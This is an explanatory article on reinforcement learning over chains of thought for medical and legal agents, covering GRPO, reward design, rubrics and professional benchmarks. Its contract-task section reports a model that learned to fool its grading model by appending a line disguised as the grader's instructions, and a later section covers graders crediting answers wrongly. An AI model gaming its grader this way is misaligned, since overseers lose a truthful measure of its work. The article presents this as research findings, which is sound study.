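# Reinforcement learning on chains of thought for professional work: rewards, recovery from dead ends, and faithful reasoning

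## How a model is trained to reason, and what a professional workflow asks of it

In reinforcement learning on chains of thought, a language model writes out its working before it answers or acts, a scoring procedure grades the result, and training makes the working that came before good results more probable. Developers had their first large successes with this method in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. They now apply it to medicine, law, finance and consulting. A task in these fields may take dozens of steps, many of the relevant facts are missing at the start, and a wrong result can look as finished as a right one. So it matters whether a model can notice and repair a mistake it made partway through, and whether a doctor or lawyer can trust the written working as an account of how the model reached its result.

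### Policies, rollouts and two ways of training

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The chain of thought is the text the model writes in this way before its answer or its next action. Writing out intermediate results helps because the model does a limited amount of computation per token, and every later step can use what is already written. A chain of thought can help in this way without being faithful, that is, without describing what actually produced the answer.

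In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning, actions and final answer. Because the policy samples tokens randomly, eight rollouts of the same task will usually differ, and some may succeed while others fail.

Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. They often follow that with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example solutions by raising the probability of each token in them. In their survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) say the main practical difficulty is getting enough good examples. This is presumably harder in law or medicine, where the people able to write them charge by the hour.

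Reinforcement learning needs no example solutions. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to score higher. The reward may come from a comparison with a known answer, an expert's checklist, or grades on the separate steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate solutions that somebody else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it to produce more attempts like its own better ones. This makes reinforcement learning very useful when nobody can write down the ideal solution, but seriously limits it when none of the model's attempts are any good.

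### The arithmetic of GRPO

The classic training rule is REINFORCE. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the algorithm samples several responses, subtracts a baseline from each one's reward, and changes the model's parameters to make responses above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. The baseline reduces noise by accounting for differences between tasks, since a reward of 0.6 may be high for one task and low for another. It often comes from a second model that estimates the expected reward.

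GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, does without the second model. It samples a group of rollouts of the same task and takes the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of rollout *i*, meaning the strength and direction of the push it receives, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is that rollout's reward. Take eight rollouts, two of which reach the right answer and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight numbers sum to zero. With only one correct rollout in the eight, its advantage would be about +2.65 and that of the others −0.38, so a rare success gets a harder push than a common one.

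If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and the numerator of every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All the advantages are therefore 0, and the rewards don't change the policy, despite the computation spent on eight long attempts. A group in which all eight succeed is just as uninformative, though less worrying.

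This quickly becomes a problem on hard tasks. If a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, about 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. At a 1% success rate, about 92% will contain none.

A second weakness is that the basic version gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct rollout, and if a failed rollout contains nine sound steps and one blunder, it makes all ten less likely. Working out which steps deserve the reward or the blame is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as tasks get longer.

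### DeepSeek-R1

Much of the current interest in this recipe goes back to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper that *Nature* later published. In its central experiment, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a model fresh from next-token prediction, without supervised fine-tuning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes two rewards: one for accuracy, based on matching the answer or running the code, and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not grade the content of the reasoning, yet during training the model wrote longer and longer chains of thought in which it rechecked earlier steps and tried other approaches.

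The experiment showed that rewarding final answers is enough to bring out these habits, with no one demonstrating them. It does not show that the reward created them from nothing, since the starting model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing in which people check their work.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started the full R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own outputs, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1's reasoning is readable partly because the model was trained to make it so, which matters to anyone relying on it as a record.

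### From a problem on a page to a workflow

A competition math problem provides all the information needed to solve it, and the episode ends after the model writes one response. A professional workflow usually requires a sequence of decisions under incomplete information. It involves requesting facts, calling tools such as a database or a search engine, producing documents along the way, and finally committing to a course of action. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to work through such a sequence.

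The standard formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t*, the world is in state sₜ, and the agent sees only part of it, the observation oₜ. The agent takes an action aₜ, and the world moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The agent is trained to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) adds the chain of thought to this loop. The model reads the goal and the observation, writes its reasoning, chooses an action based on that reasoning, and receives the next observation. In that paper's tasks, the only reward comes at the end, for success.

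In an invented example, a patient writes to her clinic for another three months of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Her message contains almost none of the information needed to decide. The agent opens her medication list and finds that a cardiologist added spironolactone six weeks ago. Both drugs can raise potassium in the blood, so the agent looks for a blood test since the change, finds none, and asks the patient whether she has had one elsewhere. She says she hasn't. The agent drafts a note and must then choose whether to renew the prescription, refuse it, or order a test and pass the request to a doctor.

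Even with a complete record, the agent would have to guess to some degree. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey mainly of agents for medical imaging, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) stress that such an agent never observes the patient's condition directly, only incomplete evidence such as images, earlier reports and the output of tools. They also judge that no current system can fully handle clinical work from end to end with people stepping in only for exceptions. For now, the commitment in the refill case would normally be a proposal that a clinician confirms.

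The legal case is a limitation defence, the argument that a claimant sued too late. Suppose a supplier sues the agent's client in England over an invoice that fell due on 3 March 2019, and issues the claim in June 2025. The period for an ordinary contract debt is six years, which would make the claim three months late. But the period is twelve years if the contract is a deed, so the agent has to get the contract and check. A signed written acknowledgement of the debt also restarts the six years. The agent finds a letter in the correspondence from May 2021 in which the client's finance director admits the debt and asks for time. The supplier therefore had until May 2027, and the defence fails. An agent that only counted six years from the due date would have written a fluent memo recommending that the client plead a defence that fails.

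Both cases mix two kinds of step. A reasoning step changes only the text, as when the agent notes that both drugs raise potassium or counts six years from March 2019. An action changes the world or reveals a fact, as when the agent sends the prescription or opens the correspondence file. Zhang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between text that leaves the environment as it was and actions that either fetch information or modify something. An action can also take the form of text. A question to the patient counts as an action because it brings back an answer that the agent could not have reached by reasoning. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because the agent can withdraw a bad inference in its next sentence but cannot so easily reverse a prescription that the pharmacy has already filled.

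### How well agents did in late 2026

The best agents improved quickly over 2026 on tests built from professional tasks, and their scores depend heavily on what counts as a pass. In APEX-Agents, a test from the data company Mercor, agents use realistic files and office software to complete assignments written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. When Mercor launched the test in January, *APEX-Agents* (2026) reported a best score of 24.0%, for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. This score is Pass@1, the share of tasks in which a single attempt satisfies every criterion. In September, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By mid-November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, at 84.2% (±4.3 points).

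Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that part of that rise comes from the clearer task specifications in version 1.1, which also has fewer tasks. They changed the grading as well. Agents had been offering several answers where only one was right, and the old grader gave credit as long as the right one appeared somewhere. The new grader gives such answers zero. Even the most consistent of the top models in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed all four of its runs on only 56.3% of tasks. That figure matters to a firm that delegates a piece of work once and cannot pick the best of four attempts.

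Other headline figures need similar care. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations and from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Mercor's November standings give Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 88.3% on it. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, that figure is a mean score from a grading model, not the share of tasks on which Opus 5.5 beat human professionals. The same standings put GPT-6 Astra first on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, with 64.5%. That benchmark grades single replies to clinicians, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a workflow like the refill.

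The legal results are the most sobering. Harvey, which sells AI systems to law firms, published its Legal Agent Benchmark in May. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks in which the agent gets an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of client documents, and has to find what matters in them and produce a finished piece of legal work. One task, on the contracts of a company in a fictional takeover, has a checklist of 57 items. A task counts only if every item passes, on the reasoning that a report that misses two of ten risks is incomplete rather than 80% useful. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08% of tasks, although it satisfied 96.30% of the individual criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also gives no credit for work that contains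 a materially misleading invention. Its best score in early December was 20.8%, for a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers.

Much of the distance between 84% and 27% may be a matter of counting. Harvey's tasks have about 60 criteria each, against about four in Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*. If an agent met each criterion 96.3% of the time, independently of the rest, it would pass 86% of tasks with four criteria and only 10% of tasks with sixty. (Gemini 4 Argon's 27% is better than that, which suggests that its misses cluster in certain tasks.)

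The same arithmetic matters for training. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5% of tasks in Vals AI's run. A policy with that pass rate, rewarded only for a full pass, would learn nothing from about two-thirds of its groups of eight attempts, because every attempt in them would fail. That share would be higher if its successes clustered in the easier tasks. Grupen and colleagues suggest using the separate criteria as training rewards, so that a memo with 55 of 57 items right would score above one with 40.

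## Rewarding answers that can be checked

Few tasks in medicine and law have answers that a program can check, unlike the maths problems used to train R1-Zero. Researchers have therefore had to find tasks that do, create them, or accept a less strict check.

A verifiable reward comes from a check that needs no judgement, such as a comparison with a known answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts verifiers into symbolic ones, such as compilers, unit tests and proof checkers; learned ones, which are models that output a score; and hybrids of the two. Only the symbolic kind strictly fits the definition, but many medical and legal papers also call a reward verifiable when a language model decides whether an answer matches a reference. That is fairly harmless when the model has to match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", but much less so when it has to decide whether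 two readings of an indemnity clause agree.

### From a kidney formula to a treatment plan

Medical arithmetic allows some of the strictest checks. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) gives the model a reward of 1 if its final number is within 1% of the value that a program calculates. For example, the Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product. For a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, the formula gives 70 ml per minute, so any answer from 69.3 to 70.7 would pass. A few legal tasks can be checked almost as strictly. *LegalOne* (2026) rewards a model for reproducing the wording of a statute, measured by overlap with the real text. It also rewards listing the articles that apply to a case, with a lower score if any are missing or superfluous.

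Exam questions have an answer key, but the examiners have already picked out the relevant facts, and finding those facts is a large part of the work in practice.

A model's answer is still easy to compare with a diagnosis code or a court order, but these reference answers only record what somebody decided. A hospital may have entered the wrong code. A criminal sentence binds the defendant, but another judge could lawfully have imposed a different one. A model rewarded for matching such records learns to predict what doctors and judges decide, including their mistakes.

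A treatment plan is even harder to check. Even a good result doesn't show that the choice was right, because the patient might have done better on the treatment she didn't receive, and nobody can observe that outcome. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, therefore treat verifiability as a continuum that depends on how unambiguously and reliably a training environment can determine whether the model met the clinical criteria.

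### The HuatuoGPT-o1 recipe

The first well-known attempt to apply this kind of training to medicine appeared in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek-R1. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so they removed questions that three small models all answered correctly, along with short questions and those with more than one right answer. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove ambiguous questions and rewrite the rest as open questions with a single reference answer, which left about 40,000.

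GPT-4o also served as the verifier, comparing each answer with the reference and returning true or false. String matching would not work because many conditions and drugs go by several names.

Half of the problems went into producing worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o wrote a chain of thought and an answer. If the verifier rejected the answer, the software picked one of four instructions at random: try a new path, go back to an earlier line of reasoning, check the current one, or criticise and correct it. GPT-4o then tried again. If three such revisions failed, the software restarted the search, and after three failed searches it dropped the problem. GPT-4o merged each successful search, including its wrong turns, into one continuous text, with words such as "hmm" and "wait" as transitions.

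The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on 20,000 of these texts, then ran reinforcement learning on the other half of the problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0.1, and a response that skipped the thinking stage 0. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. They also added a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model.

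The 8-billion-parameter version's average score on seven sets of medical and biological questions rose from 55.4% to 59.8% after fine-tuning, then to 63.9% after reinforcement learning, so the two stages contributed about equally. The questions were multiple-choice, so the scores are rather weak evidence of how the model would perform in a clinic, though they are good evidence of how it performs on exams.

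During the search, GPT-4o changed course because the verifier had rejected its answer, but the finished model has no verifier when it assesses a new patient. Fine-tuning taught it to write "wait" where a rejection used to come, but not necessarily to recognize when something is wrong. The reinforcement stage may have partly taught it to do so, since the model had to reach the right answer there without outside hints.

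### What later medical models changed

Later work added medical images to the text and chose problems more carefully. In *InfiMed2*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained their models on a corpus of 55.68 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on worked answers. To build many of those answers, they had a teacher model attempt each question eight times. They kept its explanations for questions it got right at least six times, passed questions with three to five correct attempts to a stronger model, and discarded the rest. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on problems they selected based on its results over eight attempts. This selection makes sense because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all fail or all succeed.

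This model averaged 66.73% over five benchmarks, ahead of a general model with more than twice as many parameters. The 27-billion-parameter InfiMed2 reached 73.72% without that reinforcement learning stage. But it is much larger and started from a version of Qwen3.5 already tuned to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the verifiable rewards contributed.

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to look things up in medical sources and judge whether a piece of reasoning contains errors. The verifier earns a reward when its verdict matches the label in the data, so the method uses yes-or-no answers to train a model that checks reasoning. This requires labeled data, and the verifier can be no more trustworthy than the labels.

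### Legal exams and criminal judgments

The legal counterparts mostly use Chinese data, which includes large collections of criminal judgments and national judicial exam questions. For two models from 2025, researchers tried to reward more than the final answer.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, asked whether the reasoning made the model more confident in its answer. Their training compares the model's confidence in the answer with the chain of thought in front of it and without. Confidence here means the average logit of the answer's tokens, a logit being the raw score that a model gives a token before software turns the scores into probabilities. With ΔQ for the difference, the reward is

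R = format score + correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reasoning leaves confidence unchanged, σ is 0.5 and a correct answer gets half the available marks. A gain of 5 raises σ to about 0.73, and a loss of 5 lowers it to about 0.27. An answer with a correctness score of zero gets nothing from this term, however much the reasoning raised confidence.

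The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 73.45 over five legal tasks with the information-gain factor and 70.48 without it. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from predicting criminal sentences, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 67.1%. Accuracy in calculating sums of money fell slightly. On tests outside the training tasks, the full method beat the untrained model by less than two points.

A more basic weakness is that ΔQ cannot show whether confidence rises because the reasoning supports the answer or because it states the answer. A chain of thought that ends "so the sentence is 36 months" will make the answer "36 months" nearly certain, whatever reasoning came before it.

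Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, had another model grade the reasoning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 worked examples, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, then applied GRPO to 8,000 exam questions with the reward

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. A model scores legal validity as 0, 1 or 2, using instructions that cover citation practice and the legal syllogism, in which a rule and the facts of the case lead to a conclusion. A correct, well-formatted answer with worthless reasoning earns a reward of 1.0, while a wrong answer with excellent reasoning earns 0.3.

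The grader's validity score has a small weight in the reward, but it determines much of what the policy learns once the policy gets most questions right. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, four with a validity score of 2 and four with a score of 1. Their rewards are 1.2 and 1.1. The mean is 1.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a group with four right and four wrong answers under a plain accuracy reward.

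The average score over three legal benchmarks rose from 46.6% for the starting model to 48.0% after fine-tuning and 50.4% after reinforcement learning. It reached 53.2% only with extra work at the time of answering, in which one agent criticised draft answers and another revised them. Cai and colleagues report that training with the validity reward converged faster and to higher accuracy than training without it. They acknowledge that they did not evaluate the step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether the validity reward made the reasoning more valid.

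*JPO* (2026) splits the prediction of a criminal judgment into the facts, the statutory articles, the charge and the sentence. Its reward covers legal correctness, completeness and consistency between the parts. Rewarding consistency makes sense because a sentence that doesn't fit the charge is a mistake regardless of which judge hears the case.

### A contract task, and a model that fooled its judge

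Commercial tasks rarely come with reference answers, but a firm can pay lawyers to write them. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) describes such a project at Scale AI, which sells training data and builds AI systems for businesses. The team worked with a large law firm to collect about 4,000 questions on 30 contracts of 20 to 100 pages, with answers that practising lawyers had checked. The agent could open pages and search the text before it answered, and GPT-4.1 then judged whether its answer meant the same as the lawyers' answer.

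The company reports that its best model reached 83.6% accuracy after GRPO training, against 79.6% for the best model it had not trained. When the contract could not answer a question, the trained model made something up 21% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 49% of the time. A version trained only to imitate worked examples invented answers to 95% of these questions, perhaps because few of its examples were unanswerable. The company built the test and sells the service, and it doesn't make clear whether the test questions concerned contracts that the model had already seen in training. A four-point lead over GPT-5 would also be less impressive beside the models of late 2026.

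The project's most useful finding is that, in an early version of the training, the model learned to fool the judge. It ended its answers with a line that called the question unanswerable, formatted to look like part of the judge's instructions, and the judge gave these answers high marks. After 100 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 71% with the original judge and 56% with a new prompt that guarded against the trick. After 300 steps, the figures were 90% and 32%. This is a clear case of reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better), since the measured reward rose while real performance fell. The trick would not have worked on a string comparison or a unit test, though Scale AI calls the judge's marks verifiable feedback.

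### Statutes as programs

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose adapting for law a method that has worked in mathematics, where a language model proposes a proof and a small, reliable program checks every step. The model would translate a statute into a formal language, and a checking program, which they call the kernel, would test the translation. The proposal is attractive because the reward would come from the kernel's verdict, which nobody can sway by argument.

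Part of this exists in Catala, a programming language for legislation. Its design follows the usual structure of statutes, which state a general rule and then list exceptions. If one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If none applies and the conditions of the general rule hold, it returns the general result. If two exceptions apply at once, it reports a conflict, which points to an ambiguity in the law. Catala has helped expose an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

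Deadlines are a particularly good example of answers that can be checked. Suppose a letter that starts a one-month period under the German civil code arrives on Saturday 31 January 2026. The day of arrival doesn't count. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the last day of the month, the 28th. Because that is a Saturday, the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. Each step follows a written rule, and a program can apply these rules without error.

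Heydari and Leowald propose extending Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and date arithmetic, and using GRPO to train a model to translate law into it. A translation would earn full marks if it passes both the kernel's checks for malformed operations and a set of test cases drawn from legal commentary, partial credit if it is well formed but fails the tests, and nothing if it is malformed. They say they have not benchmarked the architecture. The nearest evidence they cite is that GPT-4.1 turned French tax law into Catala code that was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time, but syntactically valid code can still state the law incorrectly.

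They describe the kernel's verdict as a "perfect reward signal", which seems too strong. A translation could pass every test and still encode the wrong rule for a situation no test covers, and training would reinforce it. They concede this gap between the law and its formal version, but argue that ordinary language models face it too, and also invent sources and miscalculate. That is a fair reply to the charge that the system would be worse than what lawyers have now, but it doesn't make the reward perfect.

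The larger limit is that only part of a case is calculation. In the limitation defence described earlier, the kernel can count six years from the due date. Deciding whether the finance director's letter amounts to an acknowledgement of the debt requires interpretation, and the kernel could only confirm that the analysis had addressed the question. Heydari and Leowald expect the calculable part to grow, because each court decision settles an open question. That may be so, but somebody still has to decide whether a new letter resembles one a court has already ruled on.

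### Choosing a treatment for colon cancer

The colon cancer study is at the other end of the continuum, where several answers may be defensible. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues built an environment from the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The agent starts with a one-line summary of the patient, then has five turns to query the record and recommend a first drug treatment.

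The model may ask only for recorded facts, such as the stage of the tumour, the result of a genetic test or a creatinine level, but it can request several in one turn. A filter rejects questions that require judgement, such as whether the patient is fit for chemotherapy. The retrieval system always returns the closest entry, even when the record lacks the requested fact. This simplification is awkward because a missing test can be the most important finding, as it was in the lisinopril case.

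No time passes in the environment and no treatment has any effect. The reference is what the patient's own oncologist decided and why, as GPT-5.2 extracted it from the clinical notes. When the agent has finished, GPT-5.2 compares the whole attempt with that reference and gives three scores from 0 to 5. One covers information gathering, with deductions both for deciding too early and for asking too much. Another covers the choice of drugs, where an exact match scores highest and an equivalent combination still does well. The last covers whether the reasoning connects the facts to the recommendation. The reward is

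R = (information + regimen + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2 if any output was malformed − 0.4 if there was no recommendation

An agent with scores of 3, 4 and 3 and no penalties would get 0.67.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 665 of the patients with GRPO and with a variant called GDPO. GRPO adds up each rollout's scores before comparing rollouts, so it treats good questions followed by the wrong drug the same as poor questions followed by the right one if the totals are equal. GDPO compares the rollouts on each score separately, then combines the results. The averages for 142 other patients were as follows.

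| Model | Reward | Information | Regimen | Reasoning | Cases finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.339 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% |
| Llama with GRPO | 0.571 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% |
| Llama with GDPO | 0.609 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% |
| GPT-5.2, no training here | 0.512 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% |

The large improvement over the starting model shows that a partly verifiable reward can provide a usable signal. The lead over GPT-5.2 is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of it comes from penalties for the 17% of cases in which GPT-5.2 failed to make a recommendation. GPT-5.2 asked 38 questions per case, compared with 11 for the GDPO model, and scored higher for reasoning. Avoided penalties account for only about a fifth of Llama's improvement over its starting point, while higher scores for the choice of drugs account for about two-fifths.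 GPT-5.2 also served as the judge, and each training configuration was run only once.

Four oncologists worked through 34 of the same cases under the same rules. They averaged 0.573, against 0.600 for the GDPO model and 0.544 for GPT-5.2. The GDPO model's higher score doesn't show that it plans treatment better than the oncologists. With so few cases, the difference may be noise, and the model had trained on hundreds of patients from the same hospital. The score also measures agreement with the doctor who treated the patient, which is why the oncologists scored only 2.91 out of 5 on the choice of drugs. If specialists lose that many marks for making their own choice, the treating doctor's plan shouldn't be treated as the only correct answer.

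### A right answer for the wrong reason

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that a check on the final action can reward a policy whose procedure would fail if the case changed. This can happen even when the answer key is perfect.

In an invented example, a model must choose a dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The US label halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The training case is an 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.6 mg/dL. In one rollout, the model checks all three conditions and answers 2.5 mg. In another, it gives the same answer but reasons that she should have the lower dose because she is over 80.

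Both earn a reward of 1, receive the same advantage, and become more probable. If most of the patients over 80 in the training set also have low body weight or poor kidney function, the shortcut will keep earning nearly full reward while using fewer tokens. But for a man of 82 who weighs 75 kg and has a creatinine level of 0.9, the shortcut gives half the dose he needs and leaves him with less protection against a stroke.

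## Rewarding answers against an expert's checklist

Checking the dose could not distinguish the two apixaban answers. A pharmacist marking them would look for the patient's age, weight and creatinine level, and could include that requirement in a rubric, which is a list of requirements for marking answers. Developers now use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to work that has no single right answer.

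### From marks to a reward

Experts or a language model write criteria for one particular task and give each a weight, positive for something a good answer contains and negative for something it should avoid. During training, a second model, the grader, reads each answer and decides which criteria hold. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

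R = (positive weights earned + negative weights avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring their signs)

which always lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a mother writes that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A fever at that age needs urgent examination, and ibuprofen is unsuitable. The rubric has four criteria whose weights add up to 15.

| Reply | Sends her to urgent care (+5) | Lists warning signs (+3) | Advises on feeding (+3) | Suggests ibuprofen (−4) | Reward |
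|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| B | no | yes | yes | no | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| D | yes | yes | no | no | 12/15 = 0.80 |

Reply B never tells the mother to have the baby examined, yet it scores higher than reply A, which does. A larger weight on urgent care would fix this example, but in a rubric with thirty criteria, the minor ones can easily add up to more than the most important one.

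Some researchers instead divide the signed total by the positive weights alone and set any negative result to zero. Reply A would then get 5/11. This changes nothing under GRPO unless a total falls below zero, because both formulas keep the gaps between the rewards for a question's replies in the same proportions, and GRPO rescales those rewards.

### Where the criteria come from

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the idea to Constitutional AI, in which one fixed set of principles guided a model's training on every task. The usual reference for rubrics written for each question is *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues published in 2025. They compared explicit aggregation, the weighted sum above, with implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole checklist and returns a single score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applied explicit aggregation to Qwen3-4B,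 a small open model, and its score on the medical benchmark HealthBench rose from 26.1 to 31.9. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 31.4 to 36.4.

HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria and point values written by physicians. PRBench has expert rubrics for high-stakes professional reasoning in fields such as law and finance. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classes HealthBench's rubrics as atomic, with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and PRBench's as analytic, with separate scores for different dimensions of quality. Both benchmarks report how often human graders agree with one another, which gives developers a standard for judging an automatic grader.

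Expert-written criteria are expensive, so many researchers train models on criteria generated by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues took their medical rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of such criteria, as did *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

### Training models for legal and tax work

The Chinese legal model *LegalOne* is trained with rubrics only in the last stage of a five-stage curriculum. The first two stages reward it for reciting statutes and for finding the ones that apply. The third uses multiple-choice questions with 16 options, so guesses are rarely correct. In the fourth, the model predicts a court's judgment and a grader compares it with the real one, accepting a prison term or fine within 10% of the court's figure. In the last, the model drafts indictments, defence pleadings and judgments, and a model trained to write rubrics supplies them. The output limit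 grows from 1,024 tokens in the first stage to about 32,000 in the last.

The order makes sense because a model that misquotes the statute will draft a bad pleading. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 56.4% to 62.4% on questions from the Chinese bar exam, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.5 points. These results don't isolate the effect of the rubric stage, and an exam is a poor test of drafting.

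*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the rewards Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax databases, used to adapt the open model Qwen3.5. The company's experts wrote questions in their own fields and refined the grading criteria. For reasoning, drafting and transactional tasks, a grader scores each answer from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria, and the software takes the geometric mean. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 average 5.5 but have a geometric mean of only 4.3, so a fluent answer can't easily make up for one serious weakness. An answer that isn't the requested type of document gets zero.

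These rubrics grade the quality of the reasoning and leave correctness to other rewards, because the grader cannot look anything up. For research reports, another procedure splits the text into separate claims and compares each with the sources cited in its paragraph. A claim scores 1 if the source supports it, 0.5 if the source partly supports it, 0.1 if it has no citation, 0.05 if the source is irrelevant, and 0 if the source contradicts it. Further rewards check that the cited authorities exist and discourage the model from citing the same one repeatedly.

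The company also measures how erratic its graders are. It has a grader score the same answers several times, then calculates

(signal / noise)² = (variance of scores across answers to one question) / (variance when the same answer is scored again) − 1

If the first variance is twice the second, signal and noise are equal. A grader that scores at random gets about zero, and the company rejects graders whose scores are mostly noise. Passing this test doesn't show that a grader agrees with experts, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge; a grader that always rewards length would also pass.

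In the smaller Thomson model, the share of claims that their cited sources support rose from 47% to 65% during the first stage of reinforcement learning. The share of uncited claims fell from 13% to about 1%, which is less impressive because the model can achieve that by attaching a citation to every paragraph. The share of contradicted claims hardly changed. The full-size model averaged 78.4 on the company's legal tests and 85.1 on its tax tests, compared with 73.3 and 81.9 for the model it started from. Those gains also reflect further pre-training and training on preferences between answers, and the company ran the tests itself.

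### When the grader gives credit it shouldn't

A rubric reward can go wrong because the grader misapplies a sound criterion, or because the rubric itself favours a bad answer. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, once with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

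Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, but the policy learns from whatever earns credit, so training makes it more likely to produce answers that the grader wrongly credits.

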